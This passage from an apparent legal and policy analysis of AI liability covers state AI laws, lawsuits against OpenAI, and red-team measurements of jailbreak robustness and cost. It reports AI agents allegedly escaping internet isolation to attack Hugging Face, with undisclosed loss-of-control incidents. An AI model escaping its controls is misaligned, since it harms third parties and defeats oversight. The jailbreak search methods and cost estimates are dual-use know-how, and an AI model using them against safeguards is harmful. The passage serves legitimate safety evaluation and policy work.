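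SB 3444 and SB 3261 both failed, and Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### What Illinois enacted

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no liability shield. It expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so an injured person can still sue for negligence, but it does not create a new right to sue over violations of the act.

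From January 1, 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they apply mitigations, review their adequacy before deployment, and use third parties to assess their effectiveness. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the cost model, tested safeguards cost $18 million a year more than refusals, so penalties of that size would not make tested safeguards the cheaper option. For most developers, the threat of a lawsuit would remain the larger incentive.

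The law's main addition is an annual independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, examines its internal controls and identifies material deviations. The auditor could therefore catch a developer that had not red-teamed its model as promised, without anyone having to sue. But the audits measure companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with a modest framework and weak refusals could pass.

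That makes the audit a process test, and the enacted law dropped SB 3261's requirement to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. The law is still harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than SB 3444 would have been. Developers must describe and justify their redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. They can follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules only if it requires comparable third-party audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as one of the law's most distinctive features, which helps explain this condition.

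NetChoice (2026) opposed the audit requirement in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, arguing that neither developers nor auditors could meet it on the bill's timetable because the necessary infrastructure did not exist. NetChoice is a trade association with an interest in lighter regulation, but the shortage it described would be an even bigger problem for a performance test, which needs auditors who can also break safeguards.

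### The RISE Act and the Texas defenses

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, offered a similar exchange in a narrower setting. It would give developers immunity when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. It would override state-law claims over those errors, except claims such as fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

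To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment. The model card covers topics such as training data, testing methods, performance and risk mitigations, at least as rigorously as other companies in the industry do. The specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including the hidden text the model receives before a user's question. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

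These documents have a more obvious use than those in SB 3444. A doctor who reads that a model often misses a certain drug interaction can check for it, and the doctor remains answerable to the patient. When a stranger uses a chatbot to plan an attack, no professional checks the output or answers for it. The RISE Act would not protect the developer in that situation, because its immunity covers only professional services.

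Its rules on redactions and updates are also stricter. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused a later injury, it would lose its immunity for that harm. But the deadline for failure modes starts only when the developer discovers one, so a developer could avoid this duty by not looking for failure modes. The model card includes performance figures, but the bill does not set a minimum score.

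Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, by contrast, a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing (including red-teaming), through feedback from others, or by following state agency guidelines. It can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following a framework is therefore not enough by itself.

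This gives companies a reason to look for problems, which SB 3444 and the RISE Act do only weakly. But the incentive is limited because the Texas law is narrow. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe its prohibitions as covering only a few intentional harms. A developer with easily bypassed refusals would rarely violate it. The act also has a separate defense that applies when another person used the system in a prohibited way, whatever the quality of its safeguards. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and its defenses do not block ordinary negligence claims.

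None of the conditions in these three measures depends on how well safeguards perform. Two of the conditions do not test safeguards at all, because the exclusions for recklessness concern what the developer knew and the Texas misuse defense concerns what someone else did.

| Measure | Condition for protection | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol | Presence |
| SB 3444 | Follow the protocol before release | Process |
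| SB 3444 | Publish a transparency report | Presence |
| SB 3444 | Agree to the EU requirements | Presence |
| SB 3444 | Agree to give a federal agency access for evaluation | Process |
| SB 3444 | Comply with a similar framework in another state | Presence or process, depending on the framework |
| SB 3444 | Foresee no material difference from a model already evaluated | Process |
| RISE Act | Publish a model card and specification | Presence |
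| RISE Act | Document known limitations for professionals | Presence |
| RISE Act | Update the documents within 30 days | Process |
| Texas act | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or agency guidelines | Process |
| Texas act | Discover it through internal review while following a recognized framework | Process |
| SB 3444 and RISE Act | Avoid reckless or intentional misconduct | None |
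| Texas act | Show that another person misused the system | None |

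## Raine v. OpenAI and the state lawsuits: safeguards as a defense and as a charge

OpenAI has no statutory liability shield, but it already cites its safeguards in its defense when it is sued over harm to a user. State officials cite those safeguards as evidence that OpenAI advertised protection it did not provide.

### The Raine family's claims and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. The suit includes claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

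According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. The family also alleges that OpenAI documented the themes of these conversations and could have stopped the dangerous ones or flagged them for human review, but did neither.

*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the family amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards before Raine's death. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* explains that the alleged changes let ChatGPT continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing outright. The amendment changed the family's accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The recklessness exclusion in Illinois Senate Bill 3444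 would have raised similar questions about a developer's state of mind, but only for far larger disasters.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats showed it did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They also said Raine had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that he intentionally bypassed the safety filters and violated the terms of use. PolitiFact notes that those terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of factual information,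 as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the very way the company had programmed it to act.

The public cannot yet check either account against the full record. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

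In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that a California court had coordinated mental health cases over ChatGPT into a single proceeding. It did not name the cases. By December 1, 2026, the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Both sides' accounts of Raine's death therefore remain allegations.

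### What a hundred referrals can show

If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT had a safeguard that activated often. How well it worked depends on how many of Raine's messages called for a referral, what ChatGPT wrote afterwards, and whether the conversation then carried on as before. A hundred referrals would suggest a fairly reliable safeguard if there were 110 dangerous exchanges, but a poor one if there were several thousand. Even if ChatGPT had made a referral every time one was called for, that might not have been enough for a user who kept coming back.

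The family can use the same number to argue that if ChatGPT recognized danger 100 times, OpenAI had 100 opportunities to do something stronger, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person. The referrals are therefore evidence for both sides in a negligence trial, whereas they could only help the developer under a presence test.

Courts also generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available. OpenAI's count is most persuasive if nothing better was practical at the time. (Employers sued over harassment have relied on their written policies in a similar way, and courts often credited them.)

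OpenAI's argument about causation does not depend on its safeguards. If Raine would have died without ChatGPT, no safeguard would have made a difference. His history supports that argument but cannot prove it, because people who already have suicidal thoughts are the users a self-harm safeguard is supposed to protect. A defendant usually cannot escape liability by showing that the victim was especially vulnerable.

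Much will depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen a user like Raine. In November 2025, the company described safeguards that help people, "especially teens," when conversations turn sensitive. That statement came after his death, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected beforehand. The terms of use are better evidence if they contained the ban on self-harm before he died, since a company is unlikely to prohibit something it has never considered.

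It is also unclear which safeguard would have protected him best. The family argues that ChatGPT should have refused. OpenAI trains it to de-escalate such conversations and guide people toward real-world support, and a chatbot that only refuses might leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Tests could help settle this, and OpenAI's February 2026 update mentions new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health. A jury might ask whether the company could have run such tests before Raine used ChatGPT, and what it would have learned.

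### When a user gets past the safeguard

The claim that Raine worked around the filters could help OpenAI in several ways, some of which would remove more of its liability than others.

In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers often try to evade restrictions, so OpenAI would probably struggle to meet that standard unless the workaround was unusually elaborate.

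Comparative fault is less drastic. The jury divides responsibility between the parties and reduces the damages accordingly. If it valued a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to the person who died, the developer would pay $7 million. Juries hold a minor to the care expected of a child of the same age and experience, which would probably limit any share of fault assigned to a 16-year-old.

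Under this rule, a better safeguard can reduce a developer's liability even if it is imperfect. A jury that would assign the developer 80 percent of the fault for flimsy refusals might assign it 40 percent for strong ones, halving the damages it pays. The developer therefore has a reason to keep improving its safeguards, whereas a shield with a single condition gives it no further reward for doing so once it qualifies.

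An intervening cause can remove liability altogether. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved others of responsibility, though they made exceptions, such as when the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. Some of the California families may therefore face a serious obstacle even if they prove that ChatGPT's safeguards were weak.

The issue also arises when a user harms someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. The company argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack.

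This is nearly the opposite of its defense in the Raine case, where the company cites how often ChatGPT responded to signs of danger. In Florida, it says it didn't know of any. The arguments are consistent, since the two users may have typed very different things, but the two defenses could reward different behavior. A developer that monitors accounts closely will learn about more threats, and that knowledge could make a duty to act harder to deny. If courts accept ignorance as a defense without asking whether reasonable monitoring would have revealed the danger, they will discourage monitoring.

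A developer can hardly argue that violent users in general are unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which researchers posed as people planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted them in more than half of their responses. It is harder to decide whether a developer should have foreseen a particular attack from what the user typed.

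*The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares a jailbreak to altering a product after sale, which can defeat a product liability claim in the United States. The comparison fits better when someone downloads a model's weights and strips out its refusals, because that does alter the product. A user who types a cleverly worded request into ChatGPT is using it exactly as OpenAI supplied it, including the weakness that the request exploits.

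The paper proposes that only sophisticated jailbreaks should break the chain of causation. A court would then consider how hard the safeguard was to bypass, rather than whether the product had changed.

Applying the proposal would require defining "sophisticated." Experts may spend weeks finding a jailbreak that anyone can then copy from a website, so courts should probably consider how much effort an ordinary user would have needed at the time of the harm. A distressed teenager might also get past a refusal through persistence alone, trying again over several months without doing anything sophisticated.

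The proposal would remove only one defense. Critics could object that it makes developers liable for other people's crimes, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer was careless, and a developer with reasonable safeguards could still win even if an amateur had bypassed them. The developer's own records would probably be the deciding evidence in many such cases. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that internal tests, red-teaming or audits could show that the developer knew about the danger.

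### When a safeguard becomes evidence of deception

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states use the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful.

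The states accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety. Much of the alleged façade has little to do with refusals. It includes OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. But the complaints also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, which comes close to accusing OpenAI of refusal theater.

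Officials have described the problem differently. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said there are "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide, school shootings or self-harm (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case, if accurate, contradicts that. The allegation that guardrails exist but are easy to bypass is more plausible, and more useful for proving deception, because visible but weak safeguards can give parents false confidence.

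Carolino reports that Iowa is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas under its Consumer Protection Act, while Nebraska relies on three statutes. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said separate suits let each state use its own laws (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Laws like these generally prohibit statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The state often does not have to prove that the deception injured anybody.

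In a deception case, a safeguard can become evidence against the company that advertised it. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot will not discuss a dangerous subject with teenagers, and a 14-year-old gets past the refusal in five minutes. If the teenager is then injured, the company can blame the workaround or argue that the injury would have happened anyway. Neither argument answers the state's claim that the company misled parents when it made the promise, and an easier workaround makes that claim stronger.

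Florida had used this approach in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with material from OpenAI's parental controls page, followed by "Not so." It then collects the company's advertisements and assurances to families before arguing that ChatGPT is unreliable and dangerous. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare its marketing and distribution a public nuisance. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* notes that Florida also relies on chat logs connected to the Florida State University shooting. The same conversations may therefore matter in both a tort case and a deception case.

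More suits of this kind seem likely. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's earlier complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer-protection and privacy laws.

OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the states' allegations might predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of those protections don't work as intended. To prove deception from such findings, the states would have to show that OpenAI told parents the protections were stronger than they were.

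The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards could do more for users than correcting the advertising. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state.

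### California's suit over inadequate safeguards

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over safeguards that ordinary users never see. In July, OpenAI's experimental AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The court has yet to decide what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether it misled the public.

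The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from models during experiments while assuring the public that it controls and monitors the tests. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and ignoring signs that agents had escaped before the attack. If the allegations are true, customers could have inferred little from a well-protected public chatbot about the risks OpenAI created in its research.

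California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap alone does not prove deception, since the state would have to show that the omission misled people. But it illustrates the danger of giving broad assurances while withholding results that would qualify them.

California is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community. Under the nuisance claim, if California proves that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, the court could order better safeguards even if the company never advertised or promised any. A nuisance may be hard to prove, though, when the danger is mainly what AI agents might do in future tests.

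### Saying less or protecting more

Deception claims, unlike nuisance claims, penalize a developer for overstating its protection, and the cost model shows why that might not lead to better safeguards. Let m be what the developer gains each year by advertising strong safeguards, and d the penalties it expects to pay if the claim is false. Leaving injury lawsuits aside, its yearly costs in millions of dollars are:

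- Refusals only, advertised as strong protection: 2 + d − m
- Refusals only, with no such claim: 2
- Tested safeguards, advertised as strong protection: 20 − m

Tested safeguards are the cheapest option only if both m and d exceed $18 million. Higher penalties can stop the false advertising, but if customers do not value the claim enough, the developer will keep its weak refusals and stop advertising them.

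The penalties could be large. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation of its Unfair Competition Law, so 7,200 violations would cost a defendant $18 million. That is a small number of violations for a product with more than 900 million weekly users, although the total will depend on how the court counts them. The value of advertising safety is harder to estimate and may often be what limits the penalties' effect.

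Injury lawsuits make honest advertising of real protection more attractive. If the chance of paying for a harm (q) is 0.3, tested safeguards save the developer $9 million a year in expected damages compared with refusals, and both thresholds fall to $9 million. A presence test that gave full immunity would remove that saving and raise both thresholds back to $18 million. Deception suits are therefore a poor replacement for the negligence claims that a shield would block.

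Saying less protects a developer only so far, because consumer-protection law also covers misleading omissions. Florida, for example, complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. A developer could often fix such an omission with a disclaimer, which costs much less than a better safeguard. But a state can also use a developer's candor against it. Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Bird quoted the remark when announcing Iowa's suit.

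Developers can also switch from specific claims to vague ones. A court can check a claim that a safeguard withstood 40 hours of expert attacks. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission," but judges often dismiss such language as ordinary sales talk. Disclosure laws such as Illinois's SB 315 make it harder for developers to stay silent, because they require developers to describe their mitigations. If those laws also required specific test results, an attorney general could compare the results with how the safeguards performed in use.

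## Red-team tests: how much protection different safeguards give

A developer's claim that its safeguards withstood 40 hours of expert attacks depends on who ran the attacks and what they counted as a success. Governments, nonprofits and developers now run many such tests. Most look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, because an attacker who finds one can reuse it. The testers report how much time or money the search took. Their results are hard to compare because each tester sets its own cut-off for how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal.

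### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The answers the testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

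AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer, so the second system might well have stopped most amateurs. AISI did not name either system, and two systems are too few to establish a trend.

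Other systems had improved much less. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. Protection also depended on the subject. AISI often found a model's safeguards against biological misuse much harder to break than its safeguards on other subjects, partly because developers design some filters for a single subject. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block. Even within one category, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

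AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how often attacks from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. It also mentions companies' decisions about which systems get their best defenses. AISI's testers have worked closely with the companies, but it gives no spending figures to support this judgment. If it is right, weak safeguards are largely the developers' choice, and legal incentives could plausibly change that choice.

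AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report, but a second does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. More recent results come from other testers.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. It built the attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, FAR.AI tried 1,000 at random and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together, without tailoring them to any model.

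The team wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked, and the other half made their harmful purpose plain.

Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team eliminated weak attacks early. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and kept it if it worked on at least half. They then tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the surviving attacks on all 72 requests on the subject. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75 percent).

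An AI model graded the answers. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. As a check, FAR.AI's staff graded 600 answers by hand, and their grades matched the model's 89 percent of the time. The model wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the real successes, so FAR.AI probably found more working jailbreaks than it reported.

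The team also asked each model all 360 questions without any jailbreak, repeating each one ten times. The first column of figures below shows how many questions each model answered at least once.

| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks from random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks from expert (of 500) | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
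| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only one plain request, so anyone judging by refusals would have rated them equal. Yet almost half of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, and none were for GPT. Grok refused about 96 percent of the plain requests, but 77 percent of the expert's attacks worked on it. Under Illinois Senate Bill 3444, all four developers could have published similar scores by counting refusals of plain requests.

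The expert's attacks succeeded most often on the same models and subjects as the random attacks, with a correlation of 0.93 for Grok and Gemini. A developer may therefore be able to find where its safeguards are weak with a low-effort automated search, even if the search understates how weak they are.

Biology was the only subject on which random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The companies' systems blocked most plain biology requests before the model began to answer, including at least 97 percent of those sent to Gemini. None of the plain requests sent to Gemini about radiological and nuclear threats, explosives or cyberattacks were blocked at that stage. This pattern fits AISI's observation about filters that cover a single subject. But early blocking cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the chemical attacks although OpenAI's system blocked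 hardly any chemical requests before the model began to answer.

The same product can thus offer real protection on one subject and easily bypassed refusals on another. A new version may not close that gap. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better on the other four subjects.

### Estimating the price of a jailbreak

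FAR.AI calculated the headline costs by dividing what it spent on queries to each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Grok's 63 jailbreaks averaged $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700.

But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find the first one. They imagined an attacker who tries candidates in random order, tests each on eight requests and drops any that fail on more than half. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on up to 103 requests in total, stopping at the first that proves universal. A sample of 103 requests is large enough to reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works 75 percent of the time from one that works 85 percent.

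The expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt times the average number of attempts per candidate times the number of candidates the attacker tries. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, every candidate needs eight attempts, and the one in ten that passes this first screen needs another 95. The average is then 17.5 attempts, or $1.75, per candidate. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker can expect to spend $175. The real formula also gives a higher estimate when the successful candidates closely resemble one another.

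By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. Both ranges exclude biology.

When a search finds nothing, the formula has no success rate to use, so FAR.AI sets a lower bound statistically. If a share p of all candidates is universal, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of candidates work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average to find one. FAR.AI got its figure of $14,200 by putting a price on a bound of this kind.

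The bound reflects how hard FAR.AI searched. It is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology safeguards of the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them. Finding a universal jailbreak for any of them could cost $15,000 or $1 million, or the pool might not contain one.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the gap between the weakest and strongest models as more than a hundredfold. Dividing $14,000 by $58 gives about 240, but that compares a simple average with a bound from the more elaborate method. When both figures come from the elaborate method, breaking Claude or GPT costs at least 69 times as much as breaking Grok on cyberattacks, and at least 139 times as much on chemical weapons. For Gemini, the gap is at least 24 to 46 times. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues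 tried.

The announcement also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok on every subject. The full results contradict this, because neither the random search nor the expert produced a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

These prices cover only queries to the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build. An amateur starting from nothing would spend more, while an experienced red-teamer might need very few queries. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

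### The Minimal Standard and attacks that adapt

FAR.AI used its collection of techniques to write a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop any known or easily discoverable version of these attacks from reliably producing usable help with the listed weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet it.

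FAR.AI calls this a floor, since passing it does not make a model secure. People can break a model that fails it with methods that competing models already block. The recommended defenses include independent filters and programs that monitor a model's reasoning. Several developers already use them, which could help a plaintiff prove that a better safeguard was practical.

The standard's largest gap is that it excludes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker or a program repeatedly revises an attempt based on the model's responses. FAR.AI left them out because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. But Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. A determined attacker would be most likely to use them on the models that passed.

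In *proprietary problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models against single-message attacks and attacks that develop over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7 percent against GPT-5.4. The longer attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude and 25 percent against GPT. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones. A test that uses only one kind of attack can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

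A model's settings can also affect how well it resists attacks. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of one Grok model, the success rate of the longer attacks fell by 45 percentage points. A test result may not apply to the same model with different settings, and users may not know which settings a company has chosen.

Claude Fable 5's perfect score calls for caution because the model had a serious weakness a month before the test. The US government restricted access to the model in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after the jailbreak had been dealt with. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, and its result may mean that the repair worked.

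FAR.AI had also red-teamed earlier versions of Anthropic's safeguards, so Anthropic may have already fixed some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods are good at finding. Those fixes would improve security, but they could also make Claude look stronger on this test than it would against an unfamiliar attacker.

### Results for newer models

All four developers have replaced their models since July, and other organizations have tested some of the new ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For biological weapons, it was 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4 percent for Astra and 5.7 percent for Neon.

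Even at these low success rates, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on the OpenAI model and 11 on Google's, if every attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies can suspend their accounts. One success is also far less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures do not contradict FAR.AI's results for OpenAI's older model.

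In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, held in late November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to 11.4 percent for the easiest. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded even once. They were volunteers competing for prizes, so a typical member of the public would probably do worse.

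Even a skilled user cannot see some weaknesses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model that OpenAI gave the biosecurity group before release. One early version had its separate biological filters switched off so that the testers could examine the model's own trained refusals. It rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested without these filters. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

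The versions with the full set of safeguards refused those requests throughout. A user, journalist or legislator trying the chatbot would have seen only refusals, with no sign that one of the layers behind them was missing. Developers can sometimes respond quickly to test results. SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its first findings on October 30, and OpenAI sent new versions a week later, on November 6.

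### What stronger protection costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much computing a strong safeguard uses and how many requests it refuses. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that it trains to recognize dangerous exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using examples it generates from written rules. Running the model with the original version, from 2025, took 23 percent more computing than running the model alone, and the filters refused 0.38 percent of users' requests.

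Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed three replacements in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first checks a model's answer together with the user's request instead of separately. It was harder to bypass but took 50% more computing to run. The second checks every exchange with a lightweight filter and sends only suspicious ones to a better filter. The third replaces the lightweight filter with a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing because it uses what the model has already computed.

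To test each system, Anthropic offered bounties to red-teamers who could find one strategy that extracted detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted if it satisfied at least half as many checklist items as an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic called a jailbreak high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and universal if it worked on all eight.

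| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Share of users' requests refused | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then better filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then better filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 | 0 |

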